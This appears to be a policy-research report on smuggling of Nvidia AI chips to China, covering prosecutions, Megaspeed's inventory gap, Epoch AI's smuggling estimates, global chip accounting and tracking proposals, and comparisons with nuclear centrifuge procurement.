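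A sale from Alabama to Florida is domestic, like Hao Global's purchase from Lenovo, so it leaves no export declaration. The group then allegedly used false paperwork and fake contracts to send the chips through Malaysia and Thailand. It received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China.

The 400 A100s reached China in the first two of four alleged exports. Law enforcement stopped the other two, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s. Investigators therefore knew enough to act before the later goods left, though they had missed or allowed the earlier shipments. They may have learned of the scheme from a seller, a bank or an informer, but the announcement doesn't describe how the investigation began.

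The company's name should have prompted questions, because an estate agency has little use for ten supercomputers. A seller who checked its business would have found no completed sales. But prosecutors claim that the supplier, Raymond, was part of the conspiracy. If that is true, the person best placed to question the order did not want to. The four defendants were arrested in November 2025 on charges that included export violations and money laundering.

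### An order that the seller questioned

In a case in Georgia, the seller did ask about the destination. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, claiming to represent a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company. Six hundred of them contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and paid more than $20 million towards the order.

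In January 2024, while the seller was preparing a compliance review, English asked it to add two partners, Stanley Yi Zheng and Matthew Kelly, to the emails. The seller noticed that Zheng's company was based in China and thought it "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied in. The following month the chipmaker tried to verify the end user in Thailand and failed. The sale did not go ahead.

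English tried again in April 2024 with an order for 500 servers in the name of another Thai company and signed another end-user certificate, but that deal also failed. In text messages that investigators later obtained, English appeared to say he had faked information about his company. Zheng told Kelly to remove every mention of China from a message meant for potential partners. Prosecutors charged the three men in March 2026, more than two years after the seller raised its doubts.

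The seller would have learned very little from the type of servers ordered, because an honest Thai data centre could have ordered the same ones. The useful clues were who was on the emails and whether anyone could find the customer. The department does not say whether the seller or the chipmaker reported the order, so their questions may have stopped the sale without starting the criminal investigation.

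### Cases in Taiwan, California and Singapore

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. According to EconoTimes, they allege that 74 of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. If each server held eight chips, those 74 contained 592. The other 56 servers may have been stopped, sold elsewhere or never shipped. Taiwan's prosecutors can examine local sales and customs files that American investigators would have to request.

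The Earthmade case in California is larger. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a technology company's owner, whom the Justice Department accuses of helping to smuggle servers worth more than $300 million. At $250,000 each, the servers would contain about 9,600 accelerators, nearly enough for a large cluster. This is a rough estimate based on an allegation, and the arrest proves neither the amount nor the owner's guilt.

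Singapore's investigation into a case involving about $390 million worth of servers began with an anonymous tip, the home affairs and law minister, K. Shanmugam, told reporters in March 2025. Prosecutors had charged three men with fraud the month before, alleging that they lied to suppliers about who would use the servers. Because the charge concerned deception in Singapore, prosecutors did not have to prove a breach of American export rules.

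Shanmugam said Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which then sent them to Malaysia. The authorities thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips but did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The tip had therefore revealed an allegedly false end-user statement but not the servers' location.

### What exposed each case

The table separates the first known warning from the evidence that came later. A blank cell means the announcements and news reports cited above for that case do not contain that information.

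| Case | First known warning | Later evidence | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | | Messages and camera recordings | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang and Shao are fugitives |
| Gatekeeper, Houston | | Detained goods and payments from China | Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty; two other men charged in 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | | Stopped exports and payments from China | Four people charged in November 2025 |
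| Thai orders, Georgia | Company compliance | Messages | Three people charged in March 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | | | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |
| Earthmade, California | | | Owner arrested |
| Singapore | Anonymous informer | | Three people charged with fraud in February 2025 |

Neither customs records nor journalism appears as the first warning in any of these cases, although reporters and researchers have found other suspicious sales. But a customs record could have been the first warning in the cases where the cell is blank. If prosecutors revealed that a particular pattern of declarations had exposed a smuggler, the next smuggler would avoid it. They also have to protect informers, as officials did in the Khan case.

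Customs papers alone would probably often have been too weak to start a case. EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles prosecution in which shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore and the paperwork appeared valid when the goods left the United States. An officer would have needed another reason to doubt the paperwork, such as a payment from China or a customer that nobody could find.

The known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only schemes that investigators discovered, and charges are easier to bring when suspects have left messages or have accomplices willing to talk. A smuggler who kept quieter, used a more convincing company and bought fewer servers at a time might not appear in these cases. The methods that exposed the known schemes may therefore work less well against those still hidden.

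## Can chip shipments be followed to a large cluster?

Following chips to a cluster requires comparing what a company bought with what is in its data centres. Nvidia counted the machines at the sites of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and found about 50,000 fewer processors than Megaspeed had imported. Journalists have connected restricted chips to a data centre in Shanghai and found Chinese companies using clusters in Southeast Asia. But nobody has published the locations of most of the world's accelerators, and the global totals are too rough to reveal a missing cluster of 100,000.

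### The gap at Megaspeed

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). According to earlier Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites. The difference is 37 per cent of the imports, enough for five large clusters.

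Smuggling would explain the gap, but some processors may instead have been in a warehouse or on a lorry when Nvidia's staff visited, or may have arrived later. Megaspeed could also have resold some, or kept them at a site that Nvidia did not see. The totals alone cannot show which of these happened, but comparing two lists of serial numbers could at least identify the missing machines, and investigators could then look for them elsewhere.

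Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed gave it a reason to find the processors. Megaspeed was a major customer, and Reuters reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The shortfall is therefore harder to dismiss than if a competitor had done the counting. American and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, but the company is not a defendant in the American case.

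The 86,000 processors that Nvidia did find may not have been lawful purchases either. C4ADS traced Megaspeed's ownership to a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. If a Chinese parent controlled the company, then from November 2023 sellers would have needed a licence to supply it in Malaysia, even if every server stayed where Megaspeed said it was.

### How Epoch AI estimates the smuggled total

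Megaspeed's missing processors are the second-largest entry in a database that Epoch AI used to estimate total chip smuggling to China. It covers allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed, and its entries add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents.

Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of this total. Epoch AI counts the Super Micro servers as 141,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed's missing processors as 111,000. The other ten cases add up to about 28,000. Two of those ten, worth $140 million and $250 million, are probably parts of the same $390 million fraud case in Singapore. The servers in that case may have gone no further than Malaysia.

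Epoch AI therefore discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers went to China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing processors did. It then reduces the overall estimate by about 20 per cent, because some reports will be wrong or exaggerated. Using the midpoint of each range, these adjustments reduce the 282,000 H100-equivalents to about 150,000.

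The next step is to account for unreported smuggling by dividing this figure by the share of all smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI puts that share at about 25 per cent, with a range of 10 to 80, although a note in the same study gives 60 as the upper end. The table uses the midpoints to show how much the choice matters.

| Assumed share detected | Approximate total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
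| 80 per cent | 190,000 |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1.5 million |

Epoch AI does this calculation with thousands of random draws instead of single midpoints. Its median for this part of the estimate is about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so using midpoints gives a similar result.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chips. Epoch AI based its figure partly on research suggesting that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It expects detection to be better for chips than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier sales. Officials also know about some cases long before the public does. For example, BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer in Southeast Asia well before the indictment.

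A detection rate of 25 per cent implies that three times as much smuggling is hidden as is known. The hidden smuggling could be about 160 schemes of the average size of the ten smaller cases, or a few more schemes as large as Super Micro's. Large schemes are probably easier to detect, because they need more servers, money and people. If so, applying a single detection rate to schemes of every size could make the total too high.

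### Checking the estimate against the Chinese market

Smuggled chips are usually sold through vendors in China, so Epoch AI made a second estimate from the market there. Selling restricted chips is legal in China, and reporters have been able to talk to the vendors. In 2024 The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

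Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and that each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sales from April to July 2025, when the United States was blocking the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export controls. The Financial Times reported that vendors sold more than $1 billion worth of smuggled chips in those months, and that one reseller handled almost $400 million of that. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for chips that companies brought in without a vendor. Its median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

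Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which gives the published median of 660,000 and a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's. The combined interval is narrower than either of the originals because errors in one estimate partly cancel errors in the other. The errors cancel only to the extent that they are independent, but five cases appear in both sets of evidence, and the servers on sale in China in mid-2025 may have included some from the Super Micro scheme.

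Other researchers have reached lower totals. Grunewald and Fist, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the three:

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
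|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | | 169,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Much of the difference in the last row comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s and B300s, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. The similar chip counts are only weak evidence that the estimates are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI modelled the Chinese market in much the same way as CNAS.

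These estimates help show whether the export controls are working, but they contain almost no information about where the chips are. A vendor in Shenzhen may know which company bought 200 chips, but counting vendors does not show how many of those chips ended up in one building.

### Are the two largest cases the same chips?

If the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases involve some of the same processors, Epoch AI has counted them twice. In April 2026 it judged that Megaspeed was probably not the unnamed Southeast Asian company that bought servers from Super Micro. News reports suggested that Megaspeed got its hardware from Nvidia and the server builder Aivres.

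In December 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice announced an indictment that connects the Super Micro defendants with Megaspeed, which makes that separation less certain. *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (Faisal, 2026) quotes an FBI official describing a "multibillion-dollar conspiracy" to buy servers for Megaspeed and other customers in China.

Even if the two cases are connected, their totals may not overlap. The 50,000 missing processors are ones that Megaspeed imported and Nvidia could not find. If Shuwei Shao, the executive added to the case in December, bought servers through his own companies and shipped them straight to China, Megaspeed never imported them, so their processors are not among the 50,000. But if Megaspeed imported Super Micro servers and then sent them on, they could be in both totals. The charges alone do not show which happened.

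In the simple calculation, removing Megaspeed's entry lowers the total from about 610,000 to 430,000 H100-equivalents. But the indictment makes it more likely that Megaspeed's missing processors went to China. If all 50,000 did, and none were Super Micro's, the total rises to about 780,000. The overlap therefore affects the total, but much less than the detection rate does.

### Counting the world's chips

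Megaspeed's gap came from comparing one company's imports with its inventory. In principle, researchers could do the same accounting for the whole world, and any large hidden cluster would appear as a shortfall. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's data to test how well this would work.

| Where the world's AI chips are | Millions |
|---|---|
| Traced to a named owner | 15.7 |
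| Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 |
| Total | 20.2 |
| Part of the total at identified facilities | about 3 (15 per cent) |

Koopmanschap and Barten call these "chips", but the unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 25 per cent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, which matches the 1.12 million in the table. The unit matters because Epoch AI's figures imply that one B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents might contain only 40,000 B200s, in 5,000 servers.

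Such a cluster would be about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million. Finding it by subtraction would require totals accurate to well within half a per cent, and Epoch AI's are much rougher. Its estimate for Google's own accelerators alone ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a difference equal to 14 such clusters.

Accounting for Iraq's maraging steel was much easier, because the steelworks knew exactly how much it had made and inspectors could see that six of the 106 tonnes were unaccounted for. The same proportion of the world's AI chips would be more than a million H100-equivalents.

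The chip totals are rough because Epoch AI, according to its methodology, estimates sales mainly from the chip companies' revenue and typical prices, without a direct count of chips. It divides Nvidia's sales among the largest buyers using Nvidia's remarks to investors, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13 per cent for 2025 because, at 11 per cent, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking share of Meta's spending during a boom in AI investment. This is a sensible way to estimate how much computing power Meta owns, but it does not trace any particular server to Meta.

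The delay between a recorded sale and a running cluster adds another error. Chip companies record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it can take weeks or months after delivery before a cluster is running. In these data, a hundred thousand chips waiting for a building to get its power connection would look the same as hidden ones.

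### Where smuggled chips appear in the totals

The 20.2 million figure includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them to somebody and recorded the revenue. Epoch AI leaves them out of China's share, so most are probably among the 3.36 million H100-equivalents listed under other owners. If all of them are in that group and Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate is right, they make up about a fifth of it.

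Outsiders also know the least about this group. Epoch AI says that its most important members are probably "neoclouds", newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, and there are dozens of others, including Megaspeed. Some of the remaining chips belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments support but companies mostly own. These projects accounted for around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

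Koopmanschap and Barten think that researchers could trace much of what remains, leaving roughly a million H100-equivalents unexplained. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. That limit holds only if none of the known owners is hiding anything, because a chip with a known owner can still be in an unknown building. About 17 million H100-equivalents are outside the facilities that Epoch AI has identified.

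Most of those 17 million are probably not hidden. Five American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and they know where their own data centres are. Epoch AI looked only for very large sites that it could check with permits, company documents and satellite images. A government that could demand inventories would locate far more than 15 per cent. It would have the most trouble with small resellers and neoclouds abroad, which are also the most likely sources of smuggled chips.

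The 20.2 million figure is also out of date. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, so the stock was probably much larger by December 2026. As the stock grows, a cluster of 100,000 becomes an even smaller share of it.

### Chips that reached a known site

Reporters have sometimes found the data centre where chips ended up. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Blackwell chips are more powerful than the H200, the best chip that exporters to China can submit for case-by-case review, so these probably arrived without permission.

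This is stronger evidence than a suspicious shipment to Hong Kong because it identifies the users and the location. The connection with Megaspeed's founder also suggests where the chips might have come from, but it doesn't show that they were among the 50,000 processors missing from Megaspeed's sites. Investigators would need the serial numbers or shipping documents of the machines in Shanghai to establish that.

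Nvidia has sometimes checked sites itself. A broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical-appliance company, according to a news report that Epoch AI quotes. The order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia's staff to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still includes William's 2,400 chips among the alleged diversions. A visit like this can show where servers are at the time, but the owner can move them afterward.

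In most of the larger smuggling cases, investigators knew of a shipment but not where it ended up. Epoch AI's researchers compiled their list of large data centres by starting with the buildings and estimating how many chips each one held, but they did not trace how the chips got there.

### Clusters abroad with users in China

Even accurate shipping records don't show when a Chinese company rents a lawfully bought cluster abroad, but reporters have identified some of these users from other sources. *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. At least 29 of them came from companies with Chinese customers or partial Chinese ownership. The customers included Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The Times used investment filings and industry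 research as well as trade records.

The filings were useful because these projects needed outside money. By the end of September 2026, American banks, hedge funds and state pension managers had put nearly $7.5 billion into companies with Chinese connections that build, supply or run data centres in the region. Companies that raise money from investors usually have to tell them something about their customers, whereas a smuggler has no reason to disclose anything. But a count of data centres with Chinese customers does not show how many chips those customers use, because a tenant may rent anything from a few racks to the whole building.

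Some of the sites are very large. *How Jensen Huang Built the Backdoor Route* (Emont, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports a visit to one under construction at Senawang, about an hour from Kuala Lumpur, that covers the area of 117 football fields. A Chinese company plans to use Nvidia chips there. A site of that size can be found without customs records, but identifying its users takes a contract, a filing or someone willing to talk.

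*O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026), a Portuguese version of a New York Times feature, reports that American companies are building in Malaysia too. The country attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). This construction makes smuggling harder to spot, because an order for thousands of servers no longer looks unusual for a Malaysian company. Emont and colleagues describe the region's data centres as a cover for alleged smuggling as well as a source of computing power for Chinese firms.

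CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) explains that the licensing rule of November 2026 was meant to close this loophole. Mustaffa reports that the rule threatens Malaysian projects that depend on Chinese demand. Existing studies of smuggling and ownership leave out such rentals. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate includes only chips that physically entered China, and its ownership figures assign rented chips to the cloud company.

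Location data do not fill the gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in its database and China 15 per cent, but cautioned that a system's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because customers can reach many of these systems through the cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the computing power they use, so even a complete map of the world's chips would mostly show Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon in their place.

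### Why some researchers would track chips, not buildings

Clusters can be found through satellite pictures as well as trade records. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts, almost all of which becomes heat. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Joshua Clymer, a researcher whose work they cite, built software to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. It found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed the four smaller ones.

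Smaller sites look more ordinary. One with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. A company could spread 100,000 H100-equivalents over a hundred small buildings that satellites would probably miss, though the chips would not work together as well as in a single cluster. Satellite pictures also cannot show who owns the chips in a building or how they got there. By one estimate there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and most of them probably have nothing to do with smuggling.

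Researchers studying how to enforce international limits on AI have therefore proposed tracking the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is the most detailed, with up to a hundred measures. These include satellites, informers, inspections of chip factories, production records and a register of where chips are.

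The argument for tracking chips depends on how few companies can make them. TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, which only three companies make. Inspectors could count every accelerator at the factory and require somebody to account for it at each step until it reached a known data centre. This could reveal a missing chip whether its new owner put it in a huge hall or a container. Satellite images would not show such a loss, though finding the chip would still take an investigation.

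Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work even if an agreement set its limits very low. But they consider only whether it is technically possible, not how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and they assume that governments will let inspectors into factories and data centres. The global totals cannot be used this way because they are based on revenue and do not list individual chips.

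Tracking would also work much better for new chips than for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding existing chips as a separate task, which would begin with owners declaring what they have. An honest company could do this from its inventory, but anyone holding smuggled servers would have good reason not to declare them. If Megaspeed's missing processors are in China, a register that started with next year's production would include them only if Nvidia and the server builders also handed over the serial numbers of chips they had already sold.

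## Are AI chips easier to trace than centrifuge parts?

AI chips are easier to recognise than centrifuge parts, and far fewer companies can make them. But the chips are harder to follow after the first sale, because they work on arrival, look the same as millions of lawfully sold chips, and can serve users in another country. No treaty requires anyone to declare where they are.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, arguing that governments can track chips because they are physical objects. Centrifuge parts are physical objects too, and Khan's network shipped them around the world for years. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) draws a closer comparison, likening a chip to a single centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. By that comparison, a smuggler who obtains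 a server with eight accelerators has something like eight finished centrifuges, whereas Iraq and Libya had to assemble most of theirs from parts.

### Few makers, and a number on every server

Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between six and 59 manufacturers, according to Sastry and colleagues, while a single company controls some steps in making advanced chips. Scher and Thiergart put the number of factories that can make the most advanced chips at fewer than 20. Because several companies made each nuclear item, buyers could often go elsewhere when a supplier refused them. Pakistan had enough design information to get its inverters copied, and Khan's network taught a factory in Shah Alam, Malaysia, to make centrifuge casings. A workshop like that could not make an H100, so every smuggled Nvidia chip came from a factory whose operator knows how many it produced.

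The small number of makers helps more with counting chips than with following them, because chips often pass through several resellers after leaving the maker. Among the known smuggling cases, the chipmaker's clearest contribution came in the Georgia case, when it tried to verify a Thai end user and could not.

Serial numbers have a similar weakness. The MKS transducers also had serial numbers, but a trader in Shanghai removed them. In the Super Micro case, the smugglers allegedly put the real servers' serial numbers on dummies. A serial number is useful only if someone can read it on the machine at its destination and compare it with the seller's list. UN inspectors could do this with machine tools in Iraq, but American investigators have no right to do it in a Chinese data centre.

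### Recognising the goods

Malaysia's nuclear experts could not identify the centrifuge parts in the police photographs, and American agencies argued for more than a year about what Iraq's aluminium tubes were for. The identity and purpose of AI servers are rarely in doubt, because a customs officer can look up the model number and nobody disputes what an H100 does. Smugglers can replace the labels, as they allegedly did in Houston, but an engineer who opened the case or switched the machine on would soon identify it.

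Radiation detectors at ports cannot pick up AI chips or new centrifuge rotors and inverters, because none of them are radioactive. Sastry and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of chips, which is true compared with uranium but not with these centrifuge parts.

A bigger problem is that recognising a server does not show whether its sale is legal. A customs officer who found centrifuge rotors in a container for Libya in 2003 would have had good reason to stop it regardless of the paperwork, but 100 H100 servers on their way to Kuala Lumpur in 2025 would probably have been a lawful sale. Its legality depended on who owned the buyer and where the servers would go next, which an inspection of the servers could not reveal. In this respect chips resemble the vacuum pumps and valves that Iran bought, which also had many legitimate buyers.

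### A million parts or one large order

Training the most advanced AI models takes tens of thousands of chips, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026, for Epoch AI). But a buyer's chance of being noticed probably depends more on the number of separate purchases than on the number of items. Khan's network needed about a million parts for Libya and found suppliers in 13 countries, and any of those suppliers might have become suspicious. The mix of goods could also reveal a programme, as Iran's orders for magnets, fluorine and a balancing machine did.

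A cluster of 10,000 accelerators needs 1,250 nearly identical servers, which one company could buy from one distributor in a few orders. The owner also needs other equipment, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that data-centre suppliers' documents could help reveal hidden sites. But ordinary data centres buy most of the same equipment, and prosecutors have not described any smuggling case that began with an order for cooling plant or network switches.

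A government could also try to hide a very large cluster by splitting it up. Scher and Thiergart consider replacing a single site of 100,000 H100s with 20 data centres of 5,000 each, working together over long-distance links. They think a government determined to break an agreement could afford this even if it made training 30 per cent more expensive. Each site would draw about six megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they judge that a state could hide it. They are less sure how well training would work at that scale.

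The number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability may also fall. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 two years later. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. Developers of the newest models still want the biggest clusters they can get, but a government worried about a particular ability, such as hacking, would have to look for smaller clusters each year.

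### Hiding among lawful sales

Somala and Bye estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly six million AI chips in 2026. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continues, a cluster of a given size will have less than a tenth of its current share of the total in two years.

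But smuggled chips are much more common than the illicit shipments in the invented example of nuclear trade. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If inspectors could check 100 servers chosen at random worldwide, they might expect to find about three smuggled ones. They would have to see the machines themselves, including those in China, because a smuggled server's papers can look exactly like a lawful one's.

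### Less time to act

Investigators often had years to uncover nuclear purchases. Iraq's capacitors reached Heathrow 18 months after the suspicious specification, and Libya's centrifuge components were still in boxes about three years after the order. Even a late discovery could stop the plant from operating.

At least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks. Complete servers can be running within weeks or months of delivery, so the charges, which came about ten months later, were probably too late to stop anyone from using them. Some purchases take longer, such as the Thai order in Georgia, which was still unfinished after four months.

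A late discovery is also less useful because what a cluster produces is easy to copy. Training produces model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI system behaves. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of these weights, which lets others use a model without the computing power needed to train it. Inspectors who find an enrichment plant can weigh and seal the uranium, but investigators who seize every chip in a cluster might still be too late to stop the model from spreading.

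### Resale and rental

Khan's customers were governments that wanted the equipment for themselves. But in China's legal resale market, the same server may change hands several times, and American investigators cannot demand to see any invoices the dealers keep. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes monitoring this market, including the repair trade, because dealers could gather scattered chips into an unmonitored cluster. The market's openness does help researchers, since reporters could interview its vendors.

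Renting chips abroad has no equivalent in enrichment, because a country that enriched uranium in a foreign plant would still have to bring it home. Chinese users have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026, which could rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report. The 2026 figure is higher than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

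### What the buyer has to declare

According to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, all but ten countries have promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Five of the ten are the nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and the other five have joined no such treaty. Countries that made the promise have to declare what nuclear material they have and where it is, and let IAEA inspectors check. Iraq, Iran and Libya had accepted these duties when they were buying in secret, but Pakistan had not.

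IAEA inspections were poor at finding secret plants. Baker looked at the four countries where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it began investigating mainly because of tips from intelligence services. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. The standard inspection agreements had concentrated on declared sites, and governments strengthened them after learning how close Iraq had come to a bomb.

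The treaty duties helped more once inspectors suspected something, because inspectors could ask a government for an explanation and compare it with other records. Syria, for example, told the IAEA that some material it had bought was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave its purpose as acid filtration. The documents became evidence because they contradicted Syria's explanation, and on their own they would have looked like records of an ordinary industrial purchase.

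Inspectors can also look for physical traces. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles, which can remain after the machines are removed. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. A running data centre gives off heat whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers, and inspectors could learn little from an empty hall about which chips it had held.

No treaty requires a country to declare its AI clusters or admit inspectors to them. Nvidia can visit some customers, and the US government can attach conditions to export licences, but both depend on the buyer wanting an approved supply. A company that bought its servers from a smuggler has not agreed to any visits or conditions. This is why Nvidia could count the processors at Megaspeed's sites but could not search China for the 50,000 missing ones.

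### When the chips are made at home

Goods that never cross a border leave no customs record. In the nuclear cases, countries shifted to domestic production one product at a time, as Iran did with wire mesh for heavy-water production. Investigators could still look for imports of the materials and machines needed to make each product.

China is already well into a shift from Nvidia's accelerators to domestic ones. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44 per cent to 678,000. These figures are from the market research firm IDC, as reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

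| Maker | Share of accelerators shipped in China, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34 per cent |
| Huawei | 28 per cent |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7 per cent |
| Cambricon | 5 per cent |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4 per cent |
| Hygon | 3 per cent |

The five Chinese makers in the table supplied 47 per cent of a market of about two million chips. IDC tracks six others, and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts the total Chinese share above half. IDC did not say which products make up Nvidia's share or whether they include the advanced B200 and B300, so Nvidia's share cannot show how many smuggled chips were sold.

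Customs records miss a smaller share of China's computing power than of its chips. Huawei's main chip for 2026 has about half the performance of an H100, according to Somala and Bye. They expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year, equivalent to about 750,000 H100s if all were that model. That is still slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling. Counting every chip that entered China, legally or not, would therefore miss a large and growing part of its computing power.

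Some trade records remain, as with the Iranian mesh. Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot make chips as dense as TSMC's because American export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Somala and Bye think Chinese replacements for these machines are unlikely before 2030. Records of imported chipmaking equipment can therefore help researchers estimate how many chips China can produce, but they don't show which data centres receive the chips.

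Researchers have to find those data centres in other ways. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with up to 286 megawatts of power for AI equipment. Finding the campus did not require customs records, but it is one of the largest AI sites in China and Huawei was not hiding it. A small site in an ordinary warehouse would be much harder to spot.

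### Could customs data verify an AI agreement?

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include customs data among ten ways to catch a country breaking a future AI agreement. Governments can study trade records without the suspected country's permission. In their main example, a region suddenly imports far more accelerators than its declared data centres need, which they think "would indicate non-compliance". They rank the method among those needing the least further research, because the United States already monitors semiconductor exports.

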